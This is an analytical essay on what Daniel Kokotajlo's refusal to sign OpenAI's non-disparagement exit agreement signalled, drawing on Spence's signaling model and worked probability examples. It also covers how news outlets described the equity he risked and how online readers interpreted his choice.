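Kokotajlo is the only person known by name to have refused with vested equity at stake. There was probably at least one more, but probably not many, because people who refused, unlike those who signed, had not promised to keep the terms secret. One person who signed hesitated to say anything even after OpenAI had released them from the non-disparagement clause, because the secrecy clause still seemed to apply. By June 2024, people who had refused could have said so to a sympathetic audience, and OpenAI had just promised not to cancel their units. A few may have stayed quiet because they valued their privacy, or because OpenAI still decided who could sell.

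## What a refusal to sign can and cannot show

Very few of Kokotajlo's colleagues refused to sign as he did. But a rare act is strong evidence of a belief only if people who hold that belief are much more likely to do it than people who don't. Michael Spence's signaling model describes when a choice separates people in this way, and it applies to the exit papers with one adjustment.

### Spence's condition

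In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines an employer who cannot tell good workers from mediocre ones before hiring them. A good worker produces 2 units of value and a mediocre one produces 1. Education makes neither of them more productive. To complete y units of education, a mediocre worker needs money, time and effort worth y in total, while a good worker needs only y/2.

Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises any worker's wage by 1. It costs a mediocre worker y*, so a mediocre worker won't do it if y* is more than 1. It costs a good worker y*/2, so a good worker will do it if y* is less than 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the good workers get the education, and the employer is right to pay them more. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice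 and the employer would learn nothing from it.

The workers in this example get the same reward but have different costs. OpenAI's exit papers were closer to the reverse. Two departing employees with the same savings and the same number of units stood to lose the same amount of money, whatever they thought of the company, but someone who was seriously alarmed had more to gain from staying free to say so. People choose by comparing benefit with cost, so the sorting works whether the costs or the benefits differ, as long as refusing costs more, relative to its benefit, for people who are not alarmed.

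People can send a signal like this without meaning to. Spence points out that a degree is still informative even if the student studied only because it pays. Kokotajlo said that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI and that he thought the policy was unethical. Neither reason involves proving his sincerity to strangers, but his refusal can still be evidence of it.

### A cost that fell due later

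In Spence's signaling model, workers have already paid for their education when the employer sees it, whereas Kokotajlo had not yet lost any vested equity when people heard about his refusal to sign.

Scholars of international relations have thought about this difference because governments also need to show that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to do this. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or tie their own hands by making a public threat, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

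Those two kinds of cost differ both in when the leader bears them and in whether they depend on what the leader does later. Quek (2020) separates these two questions in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and gets two more kinds. Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not the sender follows through, like the upkeep of a military base in an allied country. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them by following through. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four categories to AI and counts sustained verification of AI systems as an installment cost.

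Kokotajlo's refusal was closest to an installment cost. Under the equity agreement, any forfeiture would come 60 days after he left, so the cost was not sunk. It also didn't depend on what he said later, since OpenAI could have cancelled his units even if he never mentioned the company again. Unusually, OpenAI would decide whether he lost the equity. Quek allows for installments that the sender may never pay in full, and notes that the signal then depends partly on how likely payment seems.

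Signing, by contrast, gave people more to lose by criticizing OpenAI later, because the company could then take action against them for breaking the agreement. A leader who makes a public threat similarly has more to lose by backing down.

When Kokotajlo wrote about his equity on LessWrong, he may also still have been able to ask OpenAI for a new release and sign it, because the company dropped the policy before his 60 days ran out. That makes his refusal a slightly weaker signal than an irrevocable one would have been. But changing his mind would have been embarrassing once he had said on a public forum that he had given up the equity.

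### The price of refusing

The signal's strength depends on how much Kokotajlo was willing to lose, which a simple decision rule can roughly estimate. Let N be his family's wealth, W the equity at stake, p his estimate of the chance of forfeiting it, and b the value he placed on staying free to speak. The function u converts wealth into well-being, and b is measured on the same scale.

If he signs, he gets u(N). If he refuses, he gets b for certain, plus u(N) if OpenAI leaves his units alone and u(N−W) if it cancels them. On average that comes to

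b + (1 − p)u(N) + p·u(N−W).

Refusing is therefore at least as good as signing when

b ≥ p[u(N) − u(N−W)].

The right-hand side is the harm the forfeiture would do, multiplied by its probability.

Economists often use the logarithm for u, which implies that losing half your wealth hurts as much if you start with $2 million as if you start with $200,000. The estimates in the previous section were about $2.0 million for N and $1.7 million for W, so forfeiture would have left the family with about $0.3 million. The harm is then ln(2.0/0.3), or about 1.90.

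That number means little by itself, but we can convert it into dollars. For any p, some certain loss L would hurt exactly as much as the risk, and with these figures L = N(1 − 0.15^p). The table compares L with the average loss, which is p times $1.7 million. The last column shows L for a family with the same $1.7 million at stake but $20 million in total.

| Chance of forfeiture | Average loss | Equivalent certain loss, $2.0 million family | Equivalent certain loss, $20 million family |
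|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 50% | $0.85 million | $1.2 million | $0.87 million |
| 10% | $0.17 million | $0.35 million | $0.18 million |

If Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would cancel his units, refusing to sign was as bad as losing $1.2 million for certain. Even a 10% chance was as bad as a certain loss of about $350,000, twice the expected loss, because losing nearly everything hurts more than ten times as much as losing a tenth of it.

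The richer family would pay little more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, and the money matters less to them. With logarithmic utility, losing $1.7 million would reduce the well-being of the family with $2.0 million about 21 times as much. The harm depends only on the share of wealth lost, so 85% is a better measure of what he was risking than $1.7 million. If the share was 46%, as on the other reading of his comment, the harm would have been about a third as large.

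These figures probably overstate the harm to him because they leave out his future earnings. Suppose, for illustration, that he could expect to save another $3 million over his career. Forfeiture would then reduce his wealth, including those future savings, from $5.0 million to $3.3 million, and the estimated harm would fall by more than three quarters. A 50% chance of forfeiture would be as bad for him as a certain loss of about $0.94 million.

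Kokotajlo's expectations about AI also complicate the signal. Someone who expects superintelligence soon has less use for money in 2040, whether they expect it to go well or badly. An optimist about OpenAI who also expected superintelligence soon might have found the equity almost as easy to risk as Kokotajlo did, but would have lacked a strong reason to want to criticise the company.

The rule also gives only a minimum for b. A person who valued the freedom to speak at just over the threshold and one who valued it ten times as much would both refuse, and an observer could not tell them apart.

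### How far an outsider should update

Suppose 1,000 people leave a company like OpenAI, and 20% of them are seriously alarmed about it. Suppose also that 5% of the alarmed people refuse to sign, compared with 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Refuse | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously alarmed | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Not seriously alarmed | 4 | 796 | 800 |
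| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

Ten of the 14 people who refuse to sign are alarmed, as are 190 of the 986 who sign. An outsider who knows nothing else about a departing employee should start with a 20% chance that the person is alarmed, raise it to about 71% after a refusal, and lower it only to about 19% after a signature.

The two results are so lopsided because nearly everyone signs. The outsider already expected a signature, so seeing one is hardly news.

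The decision rule makes it plausible that 95% of alarmed people would sign. For someone in Kokotajlo's financial position who saw an even chance of forfeiture, refusing was equivalent to losing $1.2 million. If that person would have given at most $500,000 to stay free to criticise, they would still have signed, even though giving that much would show serious alarm by most standards.

The exit papers also offered no middle option. In a variant of Spence's example, workers can buy only one unit of education or three, and the signal stops working because three units are not worth it even for good workers and one unit does not set them apart. Similarly, an OpenAI employee could not give up a tenth of their equity in return for a milder clause, so moderately worried people signed, as did people with no worries.

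The 71% depends heavily on how many people refuse for reasons other than alarm. If 2% of the people who are not alarmed refused, instead of 0.5%, there would be 16 of them alongside the 10 alarmed people who refused, and a refusal would raise the chance that someone is alarmed only to 38%. If both groups refused at the same rate, that chance would stay at 20% however much money was at stake.

Outsiders had no good way to estimate these rates. In Spence's model, an employer hires people year after year, finds out how productive they are and corrects mistaken beliefs about what a degree means. But if nobody gets a degree, no experience will contradict whatever the employer believes about people who do. Outsiders were in much the same position with refusals in May 2024, because they knew of hardly any earlier ones.

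### Silence under a gag

Before the terms became public, an outsider might reasonably have been somewhat reassured by how little former OpenAI staff criticised the company, since they knew it well and no longer worked there.

Suppose that with no exit agreement, half of the alarmed leavers would criticise the company publicly, and 2% of the others would do so because of their own grudges. Among the same 1,000 leavers, 100 alarmed people and 784 others would stay silent. Silence would be useful evidence, because it would lower the chance that a given person was alarmed from 20% to about 11%.

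Now suppose that everyone who signs the exit papers keeps quiet, and that the 14 who refuse speak up at the same rates as before. Only about five people then criticise the company. Silence becomes nearly useless as evidence, because the silent group contains 195 alarmed people and almost everyone who isn't alarmed. Knowing that someone stayed silent lowers the chance that they are alarmed from 20% to just under 20%.

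The secrecy clause also made the silence misleading. An outsider who knew about the non-disparagement terms could have ignored the silence, but one who didn't would have assumed people were free to speak and reached an estimate of 11% when the right answer was nearly 20%. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* makes the same complaint, that people could easily mistake the silence for a lack of serious criticisms. Praise from former staff was misleading too, because the non-disparagement clause let them praise OpenAI but not criticize it.

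The post's remedy was for people who were free of the clause to say so. A commenter explained that if Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them and Alice says nothing, her silence becomes more conspicuous. This helps an outsider work out who may still be bound by the clause, but it doesn't reveal what Alice would say if she were free to speak.

But former staff might have said little even if they had never signed anything. One who signed commented that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions, but that they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. They thought critics were held back mainly by confidentiality and by informal concerns. A company might be less keen to collaborate with a critic, or might make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there, and many researchers would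 rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Another commenter said that people in policy jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan.

If these pressures are strong, the assumption that half of the alarmed researchers who left would speak out is far too high. If only one in ten would, silence would lower the chance that a researcher was alarmed to about 19%, even with no exit agreement. Silence may therefore have been weak evidence even without the non-disparagement terms that made it uninformative.

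### Other reasons to refuse

Refusing to sign is evidence of alarm only to the extent that other motives for refusing are rare or weak, and at least four other motives are possible in Kokotajlo's case.

Dislike of gag clauses is the most awkward explanation for refusing, because he gave it himself. Someone who thought the company's safety work was excellent could also have called the policy unethical. Such principled people would raise the invented 0.5% towards 2%.

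His resignation is the best reply to the objection that he merely disliked gag clauses. An employee who was otherwise happy with the company would have had no need to leave and give up unvested equity. The resignation and his email to colleagues are evidence of alarm, and his refusal to sign shows that he cared enough about being able to voice it to risk most of what his family owned.

He might also have wanted his peers' respect. Many people he knew worried about AI, and simeon_c later wrote that the 85% figure went viral several times and made him "a bit of a heroic figure" on Twitter. Spence would count this respect as part of the return on the signal, as he does the social status that comes with a degree. But a person who was only mildly concerned about AI would enjoy the admiration just as much.

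Kokotajlo had expected some praise from people in AI safety, so a desire for admiration can't be ruled out. But he disclosed the size of his stake weeks after he refused, and only because someone asked. Even then he told people not to worry about his family and said he was a bit scared of media attention. A calculating person might say such things, since modesty is easy to fake, but waiting for a question that might never have come is harder to explain as a bid for attention. By June he was giving the New York Times a dollar figure, but OpenAI had withdrawn the threat by then and he was campaigning openly, so his initial reluctance is evidence only about his earlier motives.

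Hope of reimbursement explains Kokotajlo's refusal even less. The offers to raise money came after he had refused, and they were tentative. simeon_c thought that repaying everything might be too much to ask of funders. Kokotajlo's reply did not encourage the offers.

Reimbursement would matter more for anyone facing the same choice later. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed matching half of what whistleblowers lose, because sums of $500,000 or more do motivate people. If someone in Kokotajlo's position were sure of the match and saw an even chance of forfeiture, the certain loss they would consider as bad as that risk would fall from $1.2 million to about $0.48 million.

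Reimbursement could spoil the signal by making refusal cheap, if most of the extra refusals came from people who were not alarmed. But suppose it made refusing ten times as common in both groups, at 50% of the alarmed and 5% of the rest. The chance that someone was alarmed would still be 71% after a refusal, and it would be about 12% after a signature, compared with 19% without reimbursement. Outsiders would learn more overall, because more of the alarmed people could afford to refuse.

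Doubt that the threat was real is the hardest motive to assess, because it lowers the expected loss from refusing. If Kokotajlo privately thought that no court would back OpenAI, and put the chance of forfeiture at 1%, his expected loss was only about $38,000. Many people with a moderate grievance would accept a loss of that size.

Most of the evidence suggests that he took the threat more seriously. He wrote about the equity as if it were already gone, and he has described being frightened throughout. p also has to cover every way he might have lost the money, including permanent exclusion from tender offers. Vox reported that most departing employees gave in, which is consistent with the threat seeming real to them, though some may have had nothing critical to say. This evidence doesn't establish an exact probability, but a chance as low as 1% is hard to reconcile with how he talked about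 the money, and at 10% or more the refusal was expensive.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Under the decision rule, Kokotajlo's choice depends on his wealth, his estimate of the threat to his equity, and how much he valued being free to speak, which in turn depends on his beliefs about AI. Someone with the same savings and beliefs would have refused whether or not AI is actually dangerous.

In Spence's model, education is easier for more productive people, so employers can use it to judge productivity, which is what they want to know. Refusing OpenAI's terms was easier for people who believed the company was dangerous, but outsiders mostly want to know whether it is. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because the difficulty of acquiring it may be related to one ability but not another. The difficulty of refusing had no obvious connection with skill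 at forecasting AI.

A refusal to sign does indirectly affect how likely a warning is to be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that warnings from sincerely alarmed insiders are correct 30% of the time and warnings from everyone else 10% of the time. If a refusal raises the chance that the speaker is sincere from 20% to 71%, it raises the chance that the warning is correct from 14% to about 24%. The refusal therefore increases confidence in the speaker's sincerity much more than confidence in the warning's accuracy, and it doesn't increase the latter at all if insiders are no better than anyone else at judging the danger.

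The refusal was also not tied to any particular claim. Kokotajlo was keeping his freedom to criticize OpenAI, and someone might risk a lot of money for that because they expect to learn more later. He gave his estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe in June. The equity he risked is good evidence that he was seriously worried, but someone who put the chance at 20% might well have made the same choice.

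Unlike a refusal to sign, a bet is tied to a specific claim. If a researcher had staked $1.7 million on AGI arriving by 2027, the terms of the bet would have shown roughly how confident he was. They would not have shown that he was right, because people who are wrong about the future don't know it when they bet. To judge his accuracy, an outsider would need a record of his past forecasts and how they turned out.

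### When the loss never comes

Kokotajlo's refusal still counts as a signal even though he kept his vested equity, because he accepted the risk of losing it. Similarly, the buyer of the used car is right to rely on the seller's promise to pay for repairs, even if the car never breaks down and the promise costs the seller nothing. In the decision rule, p is the chance of forfeiture as it looked in April 2024, so what happened in May doesn't change it.

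Later events can still help an outsider estimate p. If OpenAI usually left people's units alone, the threat was weaker than it looked, and a well-informed employee might have known that. An outsider could then fairly give the refusal less weight, but only if Kokotajlo knew about this practice, and he seems to have had no better information than the colleagues who signed.

The outcome does affect what other people owe him. Once OpenAI had confirmed that he still had his units, he had no loss for donors to repay. Someone who admired him for the sacrifice can reasonably admire him a little differently now that he has his money. But the refusal is as good evidence of what he believed in April as it would have been if OpenAI had cancelled every unit.

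His units have probably multiplied in value since then, but refusing to sign did not earn him that gain. If he had signed, he would have made the same gain without the risk.

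## How journalists reported the sum

Most people who heard about Kokotajlo's refusal read a sentence or two about it in a news story and never saw the exit papers or his comments on LessWrong. The wording of those stories varied a good deal between outlets.

### From a forum comment to TIME

People wrote about the equity as a loss before anyone had a figure. In the post that started the LessWrong thread, simeon_c guessed that Kokotajlo had "probably lost quite a bit of money", and another user, habryka, asked how much he had "passed up". Kokotajlo also described it as a loss, writing of "the equity I gave up" and saying it probably "would have been" about 85% of his family's net worth. He had reason to, since OpenAI had told him he would lose his units and had not yet said otherwise.

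Piper brought the story to a much larger audience in Vox on 17 May 2024. She wrote that Kokotajlo "had to surrender" what would probably have turned out to be "a huge sum of money". She was cautious in not giving the 85% or any other figure, because Kokotajlo himself had said it was unclear how to value the equity. But the phrase "had to surrender" was less careful, since OpenAI had not cancelled anything.

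OpenAI did not comment in time for the first version. It later stated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Piper added this statement two paragraphs below the sentence about Kokotajlo surrendering his equity, but left that sentence unchanged.

The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* added Altman's statement of 18 May and remarked that it seemed to contradict the claim that Kokotajlo had given up all his equity. It said that OpenAI's integrity should be judged by whether the company had threatened to take people's equity, not by whether it had taken any. In *OpenAI exodus*, a roundup of the departures, Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo "gave up his equity" and stated the 85% as a fact, without Kokotajlo's "probably" or "at least".

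Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times on 4 June that Kokotajlo said his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. The NZ Herald also ran the story. Roose added that the equity was the vast majority of Kokotajlo's net worth and that Kokotajlo was "prepared to forfeit all of it". In the next paragraph, in brackets, Roose reported OpenAI's claim that it had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so. He did not state outright that Kokotajlo still had his units.

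Three months later, TIME named Kokotajlo one of the 100 most influential people in AI. The second sentence of Tharin Pillay's profile puts what the non-disparagement clause "would have cost him" at about $2 million. Pillay gave no source for the amount, and the Vox article linked in the same sentence gives no figure. He may have rounded up the $1.7 million or used a higher share price. TIME corrected the profile the next day, but only to attribute a definition of AGI to OpenAI instead of Kokotajlo.

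### Coverage of the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 Kokotajlo was in the news again, this time for *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AI systems overtake human abilities within a few years. He wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI.

In a New York Times article that also appeared in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Roose introduced Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher who had left over "concerns that it was acting recklessly". He mentioned neither the exit contract nor the equity, though he had reported both ten months earlier. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), his colleague Douthat asked Kokotajlo why he had quit. Kokotajlo answered that the company was not on track to make the right decisions about controlling superintelligence, or about who would control it, and neither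 man mentioned the equity.

Other introductions from that spring were similar. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare, gave Kokotajlo's past and present jobs. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped turn the forecast into a story, mentioned a "dramatic split" with OpenAI that the New York Times had covered. In the biographical notes published with the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland cited the TIME list, a New York Times piece and Kokotajlo's record of predictions, but not what he had risked. Patel's long interview was an exception, because in it Kokotajlo described how he and his wife had made the decision.

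The sum later appeared in introductions to interviews. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that refusing to sign "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity". In 2026, Sobat promoted another interview in *No one is ready for what's coming* by saying that Kokotajlo "walked away from $2 million rather than stay silent".

| Date | Outlet | Amount or share | Verb | Place in the piece |
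|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-May 2024 | LessWrong, in simeon_c's thread | About 85% of family net worth "at least" | "gave up" | Reply to a question |
| 17 May 2024 | Vox, by Piper | "A huge sum" | "had to surrender" | Ninth paragraph |
| 4 June 2024 | New York Times, also in the NZ Herald | $1.7 million, the "vast majority" of his net worth | "prepared to forfeit" | 28th of 38 paragraphs |
| 5 September 2024 | TIME | About $2 million | "would have cost" | Second sentence |
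| April 2025 | New York Times, also in The Star | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Summer 2025 or later | 80,000 Hours | "Millions of dollars" | "meant giving up" | Host's introduction |
| 2026 | Blurred Culture, by Sobat | $2 million | "walked away from" | First sentence |

### Which wording fits the record

Kokotajlo never lost his vested equity, so "gave up", "surrender" and "walked away from" all misdescribe the outcome. The words were reasonable for a few weeks in the spring of 2024, until OpenAI promised in May not to cancel anyone's units and he confirmed that he still had his. Rodriguez and Sobat wrote after that promise, so they had less excuse than Piper, who wrote before it.

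Saying that he "gave up" $2 million misleads readers, because it implies that OpenAI took the money or let him hand it back, and it did neither. You could defend the phrase as a description of his state of mind, since he had written the money off.

Pillay's "would have cost" is harder to judge because the sentence leaves out a condition. It is accurate if the reader adds "had OpenAI carried out its threat", but someone who had not followed the story in May had no reason to add that. Pillay then described a choice to put freedom to speak above "financial gain", which makes it sound as if Kokotajlo went without the money. Read literally, the sentence also means that the clause would have cost him $2 million, when signing it was the way to keep the equity.

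Roose's "prepared to forfeit" is the best wording in the table because it describes what Kokotajlo was willing to do, which stayed true after OpenAI backed down. Wikipedia's editors also did well in a March 2026 copy of their article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, where they wrote that refusing "could have cost" him about $2 million and that he had confirmed keeping his vested equity. Piper and Roose both reported OpenAI's general assurance, but in these accounts only Wikipedia's editors applied it to Kokotajlo's own units. Pillay did not mention the assurance, and neither did Rodriguez in the introduction.

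The difference between $1.7 million and $2 million matters much less. A gap of under a fifth is small for units that had a price only when OpenAI arranged a sale. "Millions of dollars" overstates what he risked in 2024. The same units were probably worth several million by late 2025, but that increase came after he refused.

A more serious omission was the share of Kokotajlo's wealth that the equity represented. Roose gave both a dollar amount and a rough share, but Pillay, Rodriguez and Sobat gave only dollar amounts. People who learned of the story from TIME or a podcast introduction got a larger figure than New York Times readers did, but a worse idea of how much he had been willing to risk.

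The figures rest on Kokotajlo's own word. Roose attributed the $1.7 million to him, and the 85% comes from his forum comment. The documents Vox published showed how OpenAI could cancel units, but not how many he had. There is no particular reason to doubt him, especially since he gave the percentage only when someone asked, but repetition by several outlets does not independently confirm the figures.

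### What the sum did in each story

Piper used the money as evidence against OpenAI. Her article set out to explain why people who left the company said so little. Sutskever had resigned with a cheerful message and Leike at first with only the words "I resigned", and readers were guessing at secret projects and forced departures. Piper pointed to the exit agreement, and cited Kokotajlo's case as evidence that refusing to sign it had a price. She then argued that the threat of losing "potentially life-changing money" is very effective at keeping people quiet. The correction about the equity barely affects that argument, which doesn't depend on an exact sum or even an actual loss.

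In Roose's 2024 story, the sum supported the group's complaint about OpenAI's "hardball tactics", which he had introduced in the fourth paragraph, and showed that Kokotajlo, one of the group's organisers, meant what he said. But Roose gave the sum only after reporting the warnings. By then readers knew about Kokotajlo's forecasts, his earlier guess of 2050 for AGI, the tests of Bing in India and Microsoft's denial that the tests had used OpenAI's models. They could form a view of his claims before learning how much he had been willing to give up to be free to make them.

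Pillay reversed that order in TIME, putting the refusal and the $2 million first and Kokotajlo's fears about catastrophe and the concentration of power two paragraphs later. Pillay uses the sum as proof of Kokotajlo's conviction and also to explain his place on the list, crediting his choice with having "fuelled a wider conversation" about AI safety and corporate responsibility. This order is natural in a short profile, but it encourages readers who admire the refusal to trust his forecasts too.

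Sobat went further and put the $2 million in the same sentence as Kokotajlo's 70% estimate. Both claims had become more dramatic than the originals. Roose had reported a 70% chance that advanced AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm" humanity, which includes disasters that people survive, but Sobat gave it as a 70% chance of "human extinction".

Rodriguez mentioned Kokotajlo's equity mainly as biography, along with his job at OpenAI and the number of visitors to the *AI 2027* website. The case for taking the forecast seriously came later, in a video the podcast played. Its narrator, Aric Floyd, said that in 2021 Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots, $100 million training runs, export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step. In his article on the scenario, Roose also cited the 2021 predictions and wrote that a number of them had "proved prescient".

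Unlike the equity Kokotajlo was prepared to forfeit, a record of past predictions is evidence of accuracy, and it can also be challenged. Roose quoted Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, saying that the new forecast did not seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose also doubted that superhuman coding would lead so quickly to general intelligence. The equity would have added nothing to that argument, and Roose was probably right to leave it out.

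### Whether the contract story displaced the safety warnings

On the morning of Friday 17 May, Leike explained why he had left, writing that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Piper's article on the exit agreement came out the same day and mentioned his explanation in one sentence.

There is some evidence that attention then shifted to the contract. The programmer Simon Willison quoted two passages from Piper's article on his widely read blog that day, one on the lifelong ban on criticism and one on the threat to vested equity. His extract stops just before the sentence in which Piper named Kokotajlo and gave his reason for leaving. One LessWrong commenter wrote that most criticism of OpenAI concerned the agreements and the equity, and that even Kokotajlo had been able to share little about safety that the world needed to know. When Kokotajlo and others published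 an open letter in June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific allegations thin.

These examples might show only that the contract was easier to report than the safety concerns. Piper had the documents, the rule in them was simple, and any employee could imagine being harmed by it. The safety concerns reached journalists mostly as opinions, because the facts behind them were confidential. If nobody had leaked the exit papers, reporters would have had more room for Leike's statement, but they would still have had no internal safety evidence to print, and he and Kokotajlo could not have said much about the reasons for their worries.

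Writers also kept reporting the warnings about safety. *Article about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a separate article from that May in which Kokotajlo said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI. The post also links to Piper's article. In June Roose called the row over the contracts a "minor firestorm" and wrote that none of the company's other troubles had "stuck like the charge that OpenAI has been too cavalier about safety". He repeated Leike's criticism and gave the exit papers three paragraphs in the middle of a long account of that charge.

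By late August, a journalist could interview Kokotajlo and publish an article that did not mention what anyone had signed or stood to lose. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, published in Fortune, Goldman (2024) covered the argument about safety. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and he described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. Goldman contrasted this with the view of researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun that such risks are overhyped.

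The contract story may have helped Kokotajlo's safety concerns get attention. He had expected only a little news coverage when he refused to sign. Piper named him in May, and less than three weeks later the New York Times printed his forecasts and his complaints about OpenAI's safety reviews. Roose might have written that story anyway, since nine current and former OpenAI employees had organised a public letter. But the agreements were among the letter's main subjects. Its signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar advising the group without charge, told Roose that employees are "an important line of safety defence" if they can speak without retribution, which would make gag clauses a safety issue too.

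The contract probably drew attention away from Leike's warning for some days in May, though a blog post and a forum comment are weak evidence of how much. Counting the articles on each subject before and after 17 May would be a better test. It is much harder to argue that the effect lasted into the summer, or that Kokotajlo's $1.7 million caused it. Piper's May article didn't contain the figure, and Roose gave it one sentence.

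## What readers concluded from the refusal

In May 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Kokotajlo's behaviour "genuinely heroic", but added that they were pretty sceptical that AI takeover was a significant risk. Kokotajlo had apparently convinced this reader that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Most of the people who praised him online already shared his worries, so they had less reason to distinguish between his sincerity and his being right.

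The reactions on record come mostly from that forum, LessWrong, and Twitter posts that Mowshowitz collected on his blog. Nearly all these writers were interested in AI risk before they heard of the exit papers. Their comments give a fair idea of the range of conclusions people drew, but they don't show how common each one was among people who read about the equity in a newspaper.

### Kokotajlo's character

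Mowshowitz thought that most people who join a leading AI company in the hope of making it safer lack Kokotajlo's "moral courage". He took the case as a reason not to apply, because anyone planning to work at OpenAI and speak out later should assume that the money and their colleagues would change them too. This reasoning is sound regardless of why Kokotajlo refused, since if hardly anyone turns the terms down, a new recruit should expect to sign them.

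The forum post that proposed reimbursing whistleblowers was warmer, but it did not treat the refusal as conclusive. Its author admired Kokotajlo, who had "looked at millions" and preferred to be able to speak honestly, and described giving up that kind of money as a costly signal of integrity. The post suggested an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for people in AI who make personal sacrifices to keep their integrity. But if Kokotajlo was in line for the first award, the author wanted investigators to look into him beforehand, and thought the judges should be at least 90% confident that they would still endorse their choice in ten years.

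On LessWrong, the discussion moved from signers' character to which jobs they should hold. One commenter wanted to keep signers out of leadership roles in AI safety, and at first included anyone who had signed any non-disclosure agreement with a leading AI company. After a second commenter objected, the first accepted agreements covering specific information, but still objected to very broad ones and to those whose existence had to be kept secret. The second commenter proposed a narrower rule, that a secret non-disparagement agreement should disqualify someone from roles where others might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

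The narrower rule is better because it doesn't require judging anyone's character. Suppose a foundation hires a former OpenAI employee to advise it on which companies to trust, and the adviser never criticizes OpenAI. If the adviser has secretly promised not to, the foundation is being misled, even if the adviser signed for decent reasons. The broad rule would exclude most of OpenAI's former staff, including people who were alarmed but could not afford to refuse.

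### OpenAI's motives

Some readers concluded that OpenAI had a lot to hide. Ravi Parikh wrote on Twitter that when a company is caught doing several egregious things for very little gain, its culture is probably broken, and there are dozens of other things nobody has found out about yet. But the drafter of employment agreements who had contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI thought the non-disparagement clause was ordinary, and would have been surprised if OpenAI's rival Anthropic didn't use one too.

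The way OpenAI used the terms fits hard bargaining somewhat better than an attempt to hide a particular danger. To hide one danger, a company would mainly need to silence the few people who knew about it, but OpenAI's representative told a departing employee that the threat to equity applied to everyone. A blanket clause looks more like a lawyer's general caution, though it would also cover any real secrets, so its breadth isn't evidence that there were none. The agreement itself was the clearest thing OpenAI had to hide, and ordinary bargaining doesn't explain very well why the company forbade people to mention the terms, which even the drafter thought unfair.

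Another Twitter user, Andrew Rettek, said that everyone was looking at the affair in the context of AI safety, but that it would be a huge story at any company worth more than $80 billion. If he is right, a reader could be appalled by how OpenAI treated its staff and still have learned very little about whether its models were dangerous.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was not a lawyer and had seen only a screenshot of the text, suspected a trick in the extra promises OpenAI had attached to the general release. The reader thought people should have their own lawyer write a release without them and deliver that instead. If this had worked, Kokotajlo could have kept both his equity and his freedom to speak, and refusing to sign anything would have been an unnecessary gamble. But the agreement also required the release to be acceptable to OpenAI, so the company could have rejected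 the employee's version and left the employee to dispute the rejection in court.

Paul Crowley reported hearing an argument that Sam Altman can't have known about the contracts, because they were so bad that discovery and a storm of condemnation were practically inevitable, and Altman is too clever a strategist to have walked into that on purpose. Mowshowitz replied that he has learned to put little weight on claims that a smart person would not do something stupid. The contracts may also have been nasty without being a strategic mistake, and they weren't obviously one. By OpenAI's own account the provision dated from 2019, so it had kept critics quiet and stayed out of the news for about five years, and Mowshowitz wondered whether it would still be working if Kokotajlo had signed.

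### The people who signed

Commenters under Mowshowitz's post disagreed about what Kokotajlo's refusal implied about people who had not refused. One was shocked that nobody had done it before him and concluded, "holy cow are people greedy". Another found this uncharitable and asked whether the first commenter would really pay millions of dollars for the right to be more critical on Twitter, when in most cases extremely few people would care. A third, a self-described "trust fund baby" who likes to think they care about humanity's future, said they would at least consider refusing but would probably take the money.

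That last comment is a reason to doubt the charge of greed, since even someone with family money to fall back on expected to sign.

The charge also depends on people having known what they were giving up. Those who signed without reading to the end were careless rather than greedy. An engineer who read every page and had no complaint about OpenAI gave up very little by signing. The charge is most plausible against someone who understood the terms, believed the company was endangering the public, thought that speaking would help, and signed for the money. Such people may have existed, but nobody has identified them, and even they might have wanted the money for a sick parent or for donations to safety research.

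The replier acknowledged that AI safety researchers were different because more people would listen to them. People disagree about how much the researchers could have revealed.

### Complaints that he had little to say

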